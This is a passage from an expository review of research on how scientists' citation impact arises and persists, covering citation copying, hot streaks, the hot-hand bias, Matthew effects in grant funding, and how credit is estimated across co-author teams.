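Simkin's citation-copying model produces a pattern like Q even without differences in ability. In the simulation, 1,000 scientists each publish 25 papers, and the first citations are assigned at random. After that, authors mostly copy citations from one another and are more likely to copy citations to scientists whose work already has many. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. Under pure luck, the chance of this is about 0.2%. The simulated careers also showed a spread of Q much like the real one.

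There is good evidence that scientists copy citations. Simkin cites earlier work on how misprints spread from one reference list to the next. That work suggested that authors copy about 80% of their citations. A made-up reference in a publisher's template also collected 400 citations because authors forgot to delete it.

But the simulation leaves out the most important evidence for Q, the comparison of early and late careers, because all 25 papers appear at the same moment. Real reputations take time to build. If reputation were the main cause of high impact, we would expect the eventual winners' papers to start at an ordinary level and then improve, but the comparison shows no general trend of that kind. A simulation in which people publish over decades would be a much fairer test.

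Simkin also doubts that people with a high Q produce better work. In the data of Janosov and colleagues, the number of ratings a book receives has almost no correlation with its average rating (0.02). For films, the correlation between the number of ratings and critics' scores is 0.15. Simkin concludes that a high Q reflects a talent for marketing more than a talent for producing good work. He also describes an experiment in which a writer retyped a prize-winning novel by Jerzy Kosinski and sent it to 14 publishers and 13 agents under another name. None of them recognised it or wanted to publish it.

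Average ratings are a crude measure of quality, though, since people mostly rate books they expected to like. Simkin accepts that the correlation would probably be higher using the share of top ratings instead. Scientists also have more reason than novel readers to pick work they can use, so the results for books may not carry over to citations.

Citation counts can fail to identify great scientists, and some of the clearest evidence comes from mathematics. Simkin looked for winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, on a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists. Only 6 of the 22 winners were on it. That is 27%, compared with about 1% of all mathematicians, so citations do carry some information. But Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not on the list, so a forecaster who relied on citations would have had little reason to single him out.

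## Hot streaks

The Q-model gives each scientist a fixed level, but some scientists seem to do most of their best work within a few years. Researchers call such a period a hot streak if the person's work has clearly higher impact than usual for them. If hot streaks exist, a recent breakthrough should predict the impact of a scientist's next paper better than an old one does. There is good evidence that big successes cluster in time, but the clustering is modest, and a streak is hard to recognise until it is over.

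### Big successes tend to come close together

Most of the evidence comes from *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, a study of 3,480 artists, 6,233 film directors and 20,040 scientists. The researchers measured impact by auction prices for artworks, user ratings for films and ten-year citations for papers. In each group, the random-impact rule held for a person's first, second and third most successful works.

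But these works tended to fall near one another. Scientists' two most cited papers came back to back 1.57 times as often as they did when each person's papers were put in random order. The random-impact rule still holds because the clusters come at random points in people's careers.

A ratio of 1.57 is a small difference in absolute terms. If a scientist's 50 papers were in random order, the top two would be next to each other 4% of the time. Multiplying that by 1.57 gives about 6%, so even with the clustering, very few scientists have their two biggest successes in a row. The most cited paper was also about as likely to come before the second most cited as after it, so hits don't usually build up to a peak.

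The longer the run, the more its frequency differs from chance. The researchers found each person's longest run of works above their own median. Runs of 20 were around 20 times as common among real scientists as in the shuffled careers, though rare in both.

These results conflict somewhat with those of Sinatra and colleagues, who found that the papers physicists published just after their best one did no better than usual. Their main sample had about a seventh as many scientists, so they could have missed a small effect, but they should have seen a large one.

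### A temporary rise above the usual level

To explain the clustering, the researchers proposed a model in which each person has two levels. The level at time *t* is

Γ(*t*) = Γ₁ during the hot streak, and Γ₀ before and after it,

where Γ₁ is higher than Γ₀. For scientists, the level is the average logarithm of a paper's ten-year citations, and individual papers scatter around it at random.

In the simulated scientific careers, Γ₀ was 3 and Γ₁ was 4, so a typical paper got about 20 citations outside a streak and about 55 during one, or 2.7 times as many. The random scatter had a standard deviation of 1.3, so a paper one standard deviation luckier than average got 3.7 times the typical number. Luck could therefore easily hide a streak's effect on any single paper.

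The simulated careers showed the same clustering as the real ones, but those with a single fixed level did not. The researchers also tried models in which the level rises or falls gradually, but only the model with a sudden rise and fall matched the data. They use "hot streak" as a description and make no claim about its cause.

They then fitted the model to each real career, allowing up to three streaks per person.

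| | Artists | Film directors | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with at least one streak | 91% | 82% | 90% |
| Share of those with only one | 64% | 80% | 68% |
| Most common length | 5.7 years | 5.2 years | 3.7 years |
| Median length | 7.3 years | 7.0 years | 4.8 years |

The last two rows differ because some streaks last much longer than most. Scientists' streaks most commonly last about 3.7 years, but half last longer than 4.8 years. A streak typically spans about a fifth of a scientist's career. The average length varies by field, from about three years in chemistry to about seven and a half in geophysics.

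Streaks started at random points in the sequence of a person's works. People produced no more during a streak than at other times, so higher output doesn't explain streaks. After a streak ended, people's work returned to about the same level as before.

Scientists whose papers usually get more citations also get more during a streak, so streaks don't remove the lasting differences between people either. If a physicist's typical paper gets 7 citations, a streak as strong as the simulated ones would raise that to about 19. That is still slightly below a physicist whose typical paper gets 20 without a streak.

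Nobel laureates had 1.71 hot streaks on average before the prize, according to Li and colleagues, whereas most scientists have just one. This doesn't show that some people are prone to streaks, because the Nobel committees choose people who have had great successes, and a scientist who happens to have a second streak is more likely to be chosen.

### The hot-hand debate

Tests for streaks have misled researchers before, most famously in basketball. Players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. In *The hot hand in basketball*, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985) concluded that this belief comes from misperceiving random sequences. In their main experiment, 26 college players took up to 100 shots each from a distance at which they could expect to make about half. On average they made 49% of shots after three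 or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

More than 30 years later, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a mistake in the comparison. If you flip a fair coin three times and record each flip that comes straight after a head, six of the eight possible sequences give you at least one flip to record. The share of heads among the recorded flips is 0 in three of those six sequences, 1/2 in one and 1 in two, so the average share is 5/12, or about 42%. It is below half because each sequence counts equally in the average, even though three heads in a row gives two recorded heads.

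The same bias affects measurements of basketball shooting. If someone always has a 50% chance of scoring and takes 100 shots, their success rate after three hits in a row should be about 8 percentage points lower than after three misses in a row. The players in the experiment did 3 points better after hits on average, which is evidence for a hot hand. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias player by player, the average difference rose to 13 points.

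Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, think this goes too far in the other direction. They found strong evidence of streaks for only one of the 26 players, who made 16 shots in a row right after missing 15 out of 18. They also calculated that the experiments were too small to detect streaks of a realistic size, so the data can't show whether most players have a hot hand.

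The bias that Miller and Sanjurjo found doesn't explain the clustering in scientific careers. Shuffled careers have the same bias as real ones, so comparing the two removes it. Miller and Sanjurjo also used shuffling to check their results.

The problem of small samples does apply to scientists. If 100 shots are too few to tell whether a player has streaks, a career of 40 papers will rarely be enough to tell whether a scientist does. Data on 20,000 scientists can show that hits cluster in general, but it can still be very uncertain which of those scientists had a streak, or when.

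### How common streaks are

This uncertainty matters most for the claim that 90% of scientists have a hot streak. Before fitting their model, the researchers replaced each paper's impact with a moving average over a tenth of the person's works, or five works if that was more. One very successful paper raises every average that includes it, so a single hit can look like a run of good papers.

In *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science*, Higashide, Miura and colleagues (2024) studied 100,000 scientists from another database and confirmed that people's top papers cluster, which makes that result fairly secure. Ibrahim and Zaki found a similar pattern in open-source software, with signs of momentum that fades over time.

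The other numbers were less robust. When Higashide and colleagues widened the moving average, the fitted streaks became longer and weaker, so the usual length of about four years may partly reflect the choice of window. When they fitted the model without smoothing, only about 30% of scientists had a streak. They call their replication incomplete because limited computing power restricted part of the work to 500 people and one streak each.

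They also counted streaks without using a model. By their main definition, a scientist has a streak if at least three of five consecutive papers are among the top 10% of that scientist's own work. About 35% of the scientists had one. Some of these streaks are due to luck. If someone's 100 papers were in random order, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one such streak.

The two methods often disagreed about when streaks happened. Only 19% of the streaks found with the model matched one found by counting. This is partly because the counting rule is strict. Someone with 30 papers has only three in their top 10%, and all three would have to fall within five papers of each other. A moderate rise in level could easily fail that test, so the true share of scientists with a streak could well be above 35%, but the 90% figure is not a safe basis for a forecast.

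Higashide and colleagues also dispute that streaks start at random. In their data, single hits were spread evenly over careers, but streaks were more common near the beginning and end. Of the 45 fields with enough data, 21 had extra streaks at both ends and 18 only at the beginning. Early streaks may look more common than they are, because the sample includes only people who published for at least 20 years and an early streak might help someone stay in science that long.

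### How streaks begin

Some of the researchers behind the original study later looked for signs that a streak was about to start. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, sorted each scientist's papers into topics according to the references they shared. They then measured how widely the papers were spread over the topics:

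*H* = −(Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*) / log *n*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of papers on topic *i* and *n* is the number of papers. *H* is 0 if all the papers are on one topic and 1 if every paper is on a different one. Four papers split evenly between two topics give 0.5.

Scientists tended to work on an unusually wide range of topics before a streak and an unusually narrow one during it. For example, the chemist John Fenn had an *H* of 0.55 before his streak, when he worked on many subjects. It fell to 0.25 during the streak, when he concentrated on electrospray ionisation, the late-life work that won him the Nobel Prize.

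A hot streak was 19.2% more likely than usual to begin when scientists explored different topics and then focused on one. This increase is relative, so a usual chance of 10% would rise to about 12%. A streak was less likely than usual to begin when they explored without focusing afterwards or focused without exploring first. The topic they settled on tended not to be the latest, most cited or most popular of those they had explored. They worked in smaller teams than usual before a streak and in larger ones during it.

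These are associations, and the cause could run the other way. Liu and colleagues used the citations that papers later received to identify when each streak began. A scientist who happens to write a very successful paper has good reason to write more on the same topic and may find it easier to attract collaborators, so focus and larger teams could be results of success. The pattern remained when Liu and colleagues controlled for career stage and the impact of people's work, but that doesn't establish which caused which. A funder therefore can't assume that making scientists explore and then specialise would produce more streaks.

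### Streaks that belong to a topic or a team

A streak may also have little to do with the scientist. When a topic becomes popular, many papers on it gain citations at once, and anyone who wrote several of them will seem to have had a streak. The original study adjusted citations for the year of publication but not for the field, so it couldn't rule this out. Higashide and colleagues adjusted for both and still found clustering. But they divided science into only 66 fields, which is too coarse to remove the effect of a boom in a single topic.

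*Synchronized bursts of productivity and success in individual careers* (Ram, Nandan and colleagues, 2022) found a shared burst of this kind in signal processing. The years in which 140 researchers each published the most papers clustered around 1991, far more than they would have if each person's papers had come at random times. This shows that what looks like a personal peak can be part of a wider boom, but it is only weak evidence about hot streaks, because the study covers one small field and measures how much people published, not how much impact they had.

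Teams are at least as important. In about 65% of the streaks that Higashide and colleagues counted, the scientist wrote at least three of the five papers with the same co-author. About 40% of the streaks included a paper with roughly ten or more authors. Streaks were about ten times as likely to include a paper with over 100 authors as were runs of five papers by scientists who never had a streak. A big collaboration often publishes several important papers together, so hundreds of its members may appear to have a streak at the same time.

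Higashide and colleagues found almost no overlap between the papers in early streaks and those in late ones, which suggests that early streaks don't simply belong to senior scientists whose students share the credit. Early streaks more often involved small groups that kept working together. If such a group is the reason for a streak, an employer who hires only one of its members may get ordinary work.

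### What one hit adds to a forecast

A forecaster who sees a hit has to judge whether the scientist is in a streak. The figures in this example are invented. A streak covers 20% of a scientist's papers, and 15% of the papers in the streak are hits, compared with 5% of the rest. Overall, 7% of the scientist's papers are hits. If we learn that the latest paper was a hit, the chance that the scientist is in a streak rises from 20% to

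(0.20 × 0.15) / (0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.07 ≈ 43%.

The chance that the next paper will be a hit is then 0.43 × 15% + 0.57 × 5%, or about 9%. So a hit more than doubles the chance that the scientist is in a streak, but raises the chance of another hit only from 7% to 9%. A second hit in a row would raise the chance of a streak to 69% and the chance of a third hit to about 12%. The chance of another hit can't exceed 15%, however many come in a row.

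Failures are even weaker evidence. If the paper after the first hit isn't a hit, the chance of a streak falls only from 43% to 40%, because most papers written during a streak aren't hits either.

These invented rates are slightly more conservative than those in the simulated scientific careers, where about 19% of streak papers reach a citation count that 5% of ordinary papers reach. The example also assumes that we know the scientist's usual level. In practice, a hit by someone with a short record might reflect a streak, a high Q or luck, and we can't tell which from one paper.

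The delay in citations is a bigger problem. A hit that comes at a random point in a streak of 4.8 years will, on average, have 2.4 years of the streak left after it. If it takes 2.4 years to recognise the paper as a hit, half of such streaks will already be over. In the example, the chance that the scientist is still in a streak is then about 21%, and the chance that the next paper will be a hit is back to about 7%, the same as if we had never heard of the first. After five years, a streak of that length would certainly be over, and the chance would be close to 5%. (These sums ignore the possibility that a new streak has begun.)

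Ten-year citation counts are therefore nearly useless for spotting a streak in progress. Experts who read a paper when it comes out may recognise its importance much sooner, and could take advantage of more of the streak. Everyone else is more likely to overestimate a scientist's future work because of a past streak, since it raises the average of the whole record and, if it is over, later papers will usually fall short of that average.

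## What success itself changes

Cumulative advantage means that one success helps cause later ones, whereas lasting differences between scientists and hot streaks could both exist without this effect. Studies of scientists who narrowly won or lost a grant suggest that winning leads to more money and better jobs, but there is much less evidence that it leads to better papers.

### Why advantage is hard to tell from ability

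In 1968, Robert Merton named this process the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have plenty receive more. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) describes two ways he thought it worked. Scientists give more credit to a paper by someone famous than to an equally good one by someone unknown. Fame also attracts grants, gifted students and well-equipped laboratories, which make the famous person's later papers actually better. Merton's example was the French Academy, which has 40 seats. Whoever would have taken the 41st may be as good as many of the members but gets none of the prestige.

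Pólya's urn, a game of chance, shows how strongly success can affect later success. Each player starts with an urn containing one white ball and one black ball, draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. Drawing white counts as success, so every player starts with a 50% chance. A success on the first draw raises the chance of success on the second to two thirds, and a failure lowers it to one third. After ten draws, a player with nine successes has an 83% chance of another, and a player with one success has a 17% chance. The players' records predict their future success well, even though the players were identical at the start.

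The results look exactly like those of people whose chances of success never change but differ from person to person, spread evenly between 0% and 100%. In both cases, every order of the same successes and failures is equally likely, so researchers can't tell the two cases apart by shuffling each person's record, as they did with the physicists.

Measuring inequality doesn't settle whether advantages compound either. *Individual and gender inequality in computer science* (Lietz, Jadidi and colleagues, 2023) followed about 300,000 computer scientists for 15 years from their first paper. Inequality in the number of papers grew, but inequality in citations fell at first and then stayed about the same. Cumulative advantage can produce that citation pattern, since inequality in Pólya's urn, a model in which advantages compound, follows the same course when measured the same way. Lietz and colleagues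 conclude that the Matthew effect is real and grew stronger over the decades.

### Grants won by a narrow margin

A better test is to compare what happens to people of similar ability when only some of them succeed. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) did this with young scientists in the Netherlands who had applied for a €250,000 grant. Panels scored the proposals and funded those above a cut-off. The applicants just above it were probably no better than those just below, so comparing them is a little like comparing the winners and losers of a coin toss.

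Over the next eight years, not counting the first grant, the narrow winners received more than twice as much grant money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. By 2018, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the narrow losers applied for the next major grant in the programme, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. 10% of the losers and 26% of the winners got it, so the success rates among those who applied were about 25% and 44%. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% would have got the grant. That would close a little under a third of the gap, or less if the people who didn't apply were weaker candidates.

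Bol and colleagues found no visible difference between people who narrowly won a first grant and those who narrowly missed one in the number of papers they went on to publish, their citations or their h-index. The winners still did better in later competitions, perhaps because the first grant impressed reviewers or gave the winners time to write better proposals.

The Dutch result may be unusually large. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with data from 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of people who had won an early grant later won another, compared with 15% of those who had not. Among applicants near the cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%. Traag and colleagues estimate that winning an early grant raised the chance of a later one by about 3 percentage points,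 with roughly a 9% probability that it had no positive effect.

So most of the 11-point gap reflects differences that existed before the first decision. The whole gap is useful for forecasting who will get the next grant, but a funder deciding whether to support someone can expect the award itself to add only about 3 points.

Traag and colleagues also found that earlier winners didn't reliably get higher scores from reviewers, but did apply more often. The team estimated that a typical funded applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years, compared with 29% for an unfunded one. The study tracked applications only within each funder, so some people who seemed to give up may have applied elsewhere.

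*Science Utopia?* (2026) describes a research community simulated with language models, in which everyone near the cut-off applied again. Narrow winners had no detectable advantage over narrow losers in later funding. This fits the idea that much of the gap arises because narrow losers give up, but the estimate was imprecise, and a simulation is weak evidence about how real people respond to rejection.

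In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026), Stavropoulou and Viney studied 814 applicants to Britain's Medical Research Council and found much the same as Bol and colleagues. Winners later received more research money, but overall they didn't publish more papers or receive more citations. Women who won, however, received more citations than women who didn't. Interviews suggested that protected research time, maternity policies and mentoring might have helped. Stavropoulou and Viney adjusted for observable differences instead of comparing people at a cut-off, so hidden differences between winners and losers could have affected their results.

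### Whether failure makes scientists better

A well-known study, *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019), seems to show the opposite of the Matthew effect. It compared 561 junior scientists who had narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who had narrowly missed one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. In those five years, 16.1% of the papers by the scientists who had missed out were in the top 5% of their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners. The two groups published about the same number of papers, although those who had missed out received about $270,000 less per person from the NIH.

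These figures cover only people who later applied for or received NIH money. A near miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by nearly 13 percentage points. If the weaker scientists left, the rest would look better even if nobody had improved.

Wang and colleagues tried to allow for this by removing winners with the fewest top papers until the same share of each group remained. The gap shrank but didn't disappear, so they concluded that failure had probably made some people better.

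Traag and colleagues think this correction can fail. Suppose there are 100 winners and 100 losers. In each group, 50 people are strong scientists, with 20% of their papers among the top ones, and 50 are weaker, with 10%. Sixty winners stay, 30 of each kind, because their reasons for leaving have nothing to do with their work. Fifty losers stay, all of them strong. Removing ten weak winners makes the groups equal in size, but the winners' rate is then 16% and the losers' is 20%. Nobody has improved, yet failure appears to have helped. (These numbers are invented.)

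Their data support the same conclusion. Among people near the cut-off who applied again, those who had failed the first time had more citations in the years between the two applications. When Traag and colleagues also included people who did not apply again, they found no clear difference. The effect also disappeared at all six funders when they looked ten years ahead instead of five. One reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* thought a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund, accounted for the whole effect.

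The evidence that failure improves scientists now looks weak, but the question isn't settled. Wang and colleagues found no difference in earlier records between the winners and losers who stayed, and they got similar results when they counted everyone who kept publishing. Either way, a forecaster has little reason to expect less of someone who narrowly missed a grant years ago and is still doing research than of someone who narrowly won.

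Both studies also suggest that narrowly winning a grant doesn't lead to better-cited papers. This makes early luck with funding a less likely explanation for lasting differences in impact, though a whole career of grants or a job at a rich university could still have larger effects.

### What an honour does for earlier papers

Azoulay and colleagues tested the other part of Merton's argument, that readers give more credit to famous people. They studied scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed as investigators, a major honour in American biomedicine that comes with a large research budget. An appointment can't improve a paper already in print, so if citations to it rise afterwards, readers must be seeing it differently or noticing it more.

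The researchers paired 3,636 of these earlier papers with papers by other prizewinning scientists. The papers in each pair came out in the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and had almost the same number of citations up to the appointment. Afterwards, the new investigators' papers gained only a small and brief advantage in citations.

The advantage was mostly limited to papers published in the year before the appointment. Over ten years, those papers received about 24 more citations than comparable papers, which received 68. The gain was larger for papers in less prestigious journals, on newer topics and by less eminent scientists, as one would expect if readers use reputation to judge work they are unsure about. But a paper less than a year old has few citations to use in matching it with similar papers, and the selection panel may have recognised some good papers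 before other scientists had time to cite them.

Studies that don't separate reputation from quality can easily exaggerate the effect of reputation. Azoulay and colleagues compared papers published after the appointment, matching only the scientists' earlier records, and found that the investigators' papers received about 12% more citations. More than a third of that advantage disappeared when they compared papers in the same journal, so part of what looked like an effect of reputation came from differences between the papers.

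### Separating what lasts from what fades

Ibrahim and Zaki looked for cumulative advantage differently, by measuring how quickly the link between a person's works fades. They used data from 2015 to September 2025 from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They treated each person's contribution to a project as one work and counted the packages relying on it five years later, adjusting for the year and the type of software.

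The records covered 6.15 million people, of whom 908,417 had worked on projects that published packages. Each of the two halves of the data had about 14,000 careers with at least five works. People's biggest hits came very slightly earlier than chance would predict. In one half, the biggest hit came on average 54.8% of the way through a person's works, compared with 56.2% if the order had been random. The random figure is above 50% because the last work counts as 100%. To match chance, the biggest hit would have to move to a different tenth of the person's works in only about two careers in a hundred.

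To separate lasting differences from momentum, Ibrahim and Zaki calculated the correlation between the impacts of works *k* places apart in a career, and fitted the curve

*r*(*k*) = A + B·*dᵏ*.

A is the permanent part of the correlation. B sets the size of the temporary part, and *d* is the fraction of it that remains after each further step. If A were 0.25, B 0.30 and *d* 0.5, the correlation would be 0.40 for neighbouring works, about 0.33 for works two places apart and almost exactly 0.25 for works ten places apart.

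In the real data, A was about 0.25, the share mentioned earlier for the stable personal factor. It was above zero in all 54 versions of the analysis, which used different measures of impact, ways of sharing credit and minimum career lengths. This is good evidence that some people's work has more impact than other people's throughout the period the data cover.

The split between lasting differences and momentum is much less certain. Ibrahim and Zaki measured the lasting share as A/(A + B), which was 0.19 in one half and 0.18 in the other, so they say that only about a fifth of the persistence in a person's impact is lasting. But they had no data on package dependencies between January 2020 and August 2022, and estimated the missing values from those on either side. This makes impact look smoother than it was, which can be mistaken for momentum. Without the estimated values, the lasting share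 rose to 1.00 in one half and 0.35 in the other, while A changed only to 0.31 and 0.27.

Another reason to distrust the figure of a fifth is that the fitted curve implies an impossible correlation. For works zero places apart, the curve gives a correlation of A + B, which is more than 1.3 in the main analysis, although no correlation can exceed 1. The temporary part also fades almost completely by the next work, so most of the correlation on the fitted curve comes from A, even for neighbouring works.

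As with Q, a large A needn't reflect talent. In Pólya's urn, the correlation between any two draws is one third, however far apart they are. The method would treat all of this correlation as lasting, even though it comes entirely from early luck. The method can identify advantages that fade, but it can't distinguish a permanent advantage from talent.

Ibrahim and Zaki also asked whether generative AI had changed how much success depends on the person. They compared works that 421 people started before 2020 with works the same people started from January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. Their measure of this, A, rose from 0.29 to 0.38. But it also rose by 0.06 in an earlier group who had only grown older, so only about 0.035 of the increase might be due to AI.

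That estimate's uncertainty range is −0.22 to +0.23, so the researchers found no sign of a break but can't rule out that AI made lasting differences much smaller or much larger. They also had to leave out about half of the later works, which were too recent to measure. The study doesn't cover people who started programming after 2022 or AI tools released after September 2025.

### After the highest prizes

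Success doesn't always lead to more success, and people who win the greatest honours often don't pull further ahead. Citations to Nobel laureates' new papers tend to dip after the prize, though they seem to recover within a few years.

The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran found a clearer drop among winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics for people aged about 40 or younger. They compared the winners with contenders who had not won. Both groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, after which the winners fell behind. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because the contenders had similar records and should have fallen back too. The winners turned more often to unfamiliar subjects, which take time to learn. A forecast of steady output would have been wrong, though fewer papers don't necessarily mean fewer important discoveries.

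Repeat Nobel Prizes seem to offer a simple test of whether one great discovery predicts another. From 1901 to 2025, about 660 people won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine. Only four of them won two: Marie Curie, John Bardeen, Frederick Sanger and Barry Sharpless. (Linus Pauling's second was the Peace Prize.) That is about 0.6%, which is still far higher than an ordinary scientist's chance of winning one. If that chance were one in 10,000, as in the earlier illustration, laureates would be about 60 times as likely to win again as other scientists are to win at all.

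Neither figure is a good measure of ability. The committees reward particular discoveries, and no more than three people can share a prize. There are more deserving discoveries than prizes, so a committee may prefer someone who has never won, although the rules allow a second award. Recognition is also slow. Sanger's prizes were 22 years apart and Sharpless's 21, and many laureates are already old when they win their first prize. Many more than four laureates may therefore have made a second discovery as important as their first.

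Second prizes can also overstate how often laureates make another breakthrough. Laureates are famous and have influential friends, which might help them win again. Two prizes can also be for related work, as both of Curie's were for work on radioactivity. Counting how many of a laureate's later papers become hits is a better test than waiting for a second prize.

### When the resources go away

A record that depends on resources is a good guide to future work only while those resources last. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* that the NIH unexpectedly ended 2,291 active grants in early 2025, withdrawing $2.45 billion. The affected scientists' publication records hadn't changed, but any forecast that assumed their projects would continue was out of date.

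The same problem arises when a scientist changes jobs. Suppose a scientist's typical paper gets 20 citations, 1.5 times what it would get elsewhere, because of their laboratory's equipment and staff. If they move somewhere without those advantages, their typical paper should get about 13. Another scientist who averages 20 in an ordinary laboratory should still get about 20 after moving to a similar one. Their citation records before the move could be identical, so a forecaster would need to know where each had worked to predict whose citations would fall.

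Nobody has a reliable figure to replace the invented 1.5. The near-miss studies suggest that one grant makes little difference to the quality of someone's papers, so losing one may not matter much if others remain. Losing a whole laboratory is a much bigger change, and the studies don't show how much of a scientist's record would survive it.

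## Teams and the credit of individuals

Success attracts resources, including colleagues, whose work is the hardest of these to separate from a scientist's own. About 90% of publications in science and engineering have more than one author, according to *The Science of Collaboration*, so nearly every scientist's citation record also reflects their co-authors' work. Researchers can estimate what each person adds by tracking people as they change teams. The results suggest that a strong scientist's papers do much worse with weaker co-authors. Among inventors, though, differences between people explain far more than differences between the companies they work for.

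The usual ways of counting citations give everyone who wrote a paper equal credit, even if one person had the idea and another checked the figures. If five people write a paper that gets 100 citations, one common method adds all 100 to each author's record, and another gives each author 20.

Sinatra and colleagues found that leaving out any single collaborator changes a physicist's Q only slightly, so one brilliant partner rarely accounts for a high Q. But a laboratory full of good colleagues could still account for one, because the analysis leaves out only one of them at a time.

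### Estimating a person's impact from their teams

Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, tackled the problem with data on 24 million papers and 3.9 million US patents. They gave each person an individual citation index, which is the impact expected of that person's work when they work alone. The expected impact of a team's work is

*y* = *βₙ* × [(*a₁ʳ* + *a₂ʳ* + … + *aₙʳ*) / *n*]^(1/*r*),

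where *a₁* to *aₙ* are the members' indices, *n* is the number of members and *βₙ* is a factor for teams of that size. The rest of the formula is a generalized mean, a kind of average in which the exponent *r* determines whether the stronger or the weaker members count for more. The table shows how much this matters for a paper by two people with indices of 20 and 5, using a team-size factor of 2.05.

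| Exponent *r* | Average of 20 and 5 | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (only the stronger author counts) | 20 | 41 |
| 1 (ordinary average) | 12.5 | 25.6 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 8 | 16.4 |
| −1.49 | 7.3 | 15.1 |
| Very negative (only the weaker author counts) | 5 | 10.3 |

Across fields, the median exponent was −1.49 for papers and −0.95 for patents. Both are close to −1, the exponent that gives the harmonic mean, so a team's impact depends more on its weaker members than on its stronger ones. The team-size factor for two people was 2.05 for papers and 1.44 for patents. Two equally good scientists can therefore expect about twice as many citations for a joint paper as either would get for a solo paper.

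With the harmonic mean, two authors with an index of 20 should get 20 × 2.05 = 41 citations. If one has an index of 20 and the other 5, the sum is

2 / (1/20 + 1/5) × 2.05 = 8 × 2.05 = 16.4.

That is less than the stronger author would get alone, but more than three times what the weaker one would. The stronger author gains from the partnership only if the other's index is at least about a third of their own for papers, or just over half for patents.

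If two scientists each have an index of 20 and their joint papers usually get 41 citations, an employer who hires one of them knowing only that citation count could easily be disappointed. That scientist's solo papers should get about 20 citations, and their papers with a colleague whose index is 5 should get about 16, even though the scientist is exactly as good as before.

Teamwork also takes up two people's time. If the two authors with an index of 20 each wrote a paper alone instead, they could expect 40 citations in total, almost as many as for the joint paper. But the joint paper is more likely to be a breakthrough. If we treat these figures as typical citation counts and use Sinatra and colleagues' estimate of luck, the joint paper has about a 5% chance of reaching 200 citations, while the chance that at least one of the two solo papers would do so is under 2%.

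### How following people between teams works

The method can estimate the indices of people who never publish alone. Suppose A and B's joint papers average 41 citations, C's papers with A average 16.4, and C's papers with B also average 16.4. With the harmonic mean and a factor of 2.05, the only indices that fit all three averages are 20 for A, 20 for B and 5 for C.

If A and B had only ever worked with each other, their 41 citations would fit two people with an index of 20 each, or one with 50 and one with 12.5, and nobody could tell from the citation data which was right. Real papers also vary a great deal by luck, so the method needs many papers written by different combinations of people. It is therefore least useful for lifelong partnerships and for young scientists who have published only with their supervisor.

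Ahmadpoor and Jones also tested their index on papers and patents they had left out of the estimation. It predicted the impact of these works more accurately than existing measures of individuals did, which suggests that accounting for co-authors improves forecasts.

But the estimates are descriptive and don't show what would happen if a team's members changed. A prominent scientist might save their best ideas for projects with strong colleagues and write up minor ones with students. Papers with students would then get fewer citations even if the students did excellent work, and replacing a student with a professor might not increase citations.

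Weaker members might really hold a team back, and specialisation is a plausible reason. In Freund's *Superstar Teams*, a theoretical model of companies, workers specialise in different tasks. This makes the team more productive, but it also gives the least capable member a disproportionate effect on the result, because the others no longer do that person's part. Freund uses the model to explain wage differences between companies, so it supports the idea only by analogy. The scientific equivalent would be a paper with a brilliant theory and a badly run experiment.

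### When strong people work together

If weaker members affect a team's results more than stronger ones do, strong scientists have good reason to work with each other. For example, if two scientists have an index of 20 and two have an index of 5, the two pairs' papers should get about 51 citations in total when equals work together, but only about 33 when each strong scientist works with a weaker one.

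Ahmadpoor and Jones found that people tend to work with others of similar impact. Economists call this sorting, and it makes individual records misleading, because someone with good papers probably also had good colleagues.

Econometricians have a method for measuring how much of the variation in teams' results comes from sorting. The simpler version assumes that team members' contributions add up. For teams of two, the variance of the results is

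Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) + 2 Cov(*a*, *b*) + Var(luck),

where *a* and *b* are the two members' contributions. The first two terms reflect differences between people. The covariance term reflects sorting, and it would be zero if people chose their partners at random.

Suppose the contributions of two partners each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Luck aside, the variance of the teams' results is then 3, of which 1 comes from sorting. A researcher whose own contribution is one point above average will usually have a partner who is half a point above average, so their papers will be about 1.5 points above average. If the researcher moves to a place with average colleagues, their papers should fall to about one point above average.

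Luck biases estimates of these terms in two ways. A person's estimated contribution includes some luck, which makes people seem to differ more than they do. Luck also makes it harder to see sorting, the tendency of strong people to work with each other. A joint paper fixes the sum of its coauthors' contributions, so an estimate that is too high for one tends to be too low for another, and strong people seem to work with weak ones more often than they really do. The method corrects for both errors.

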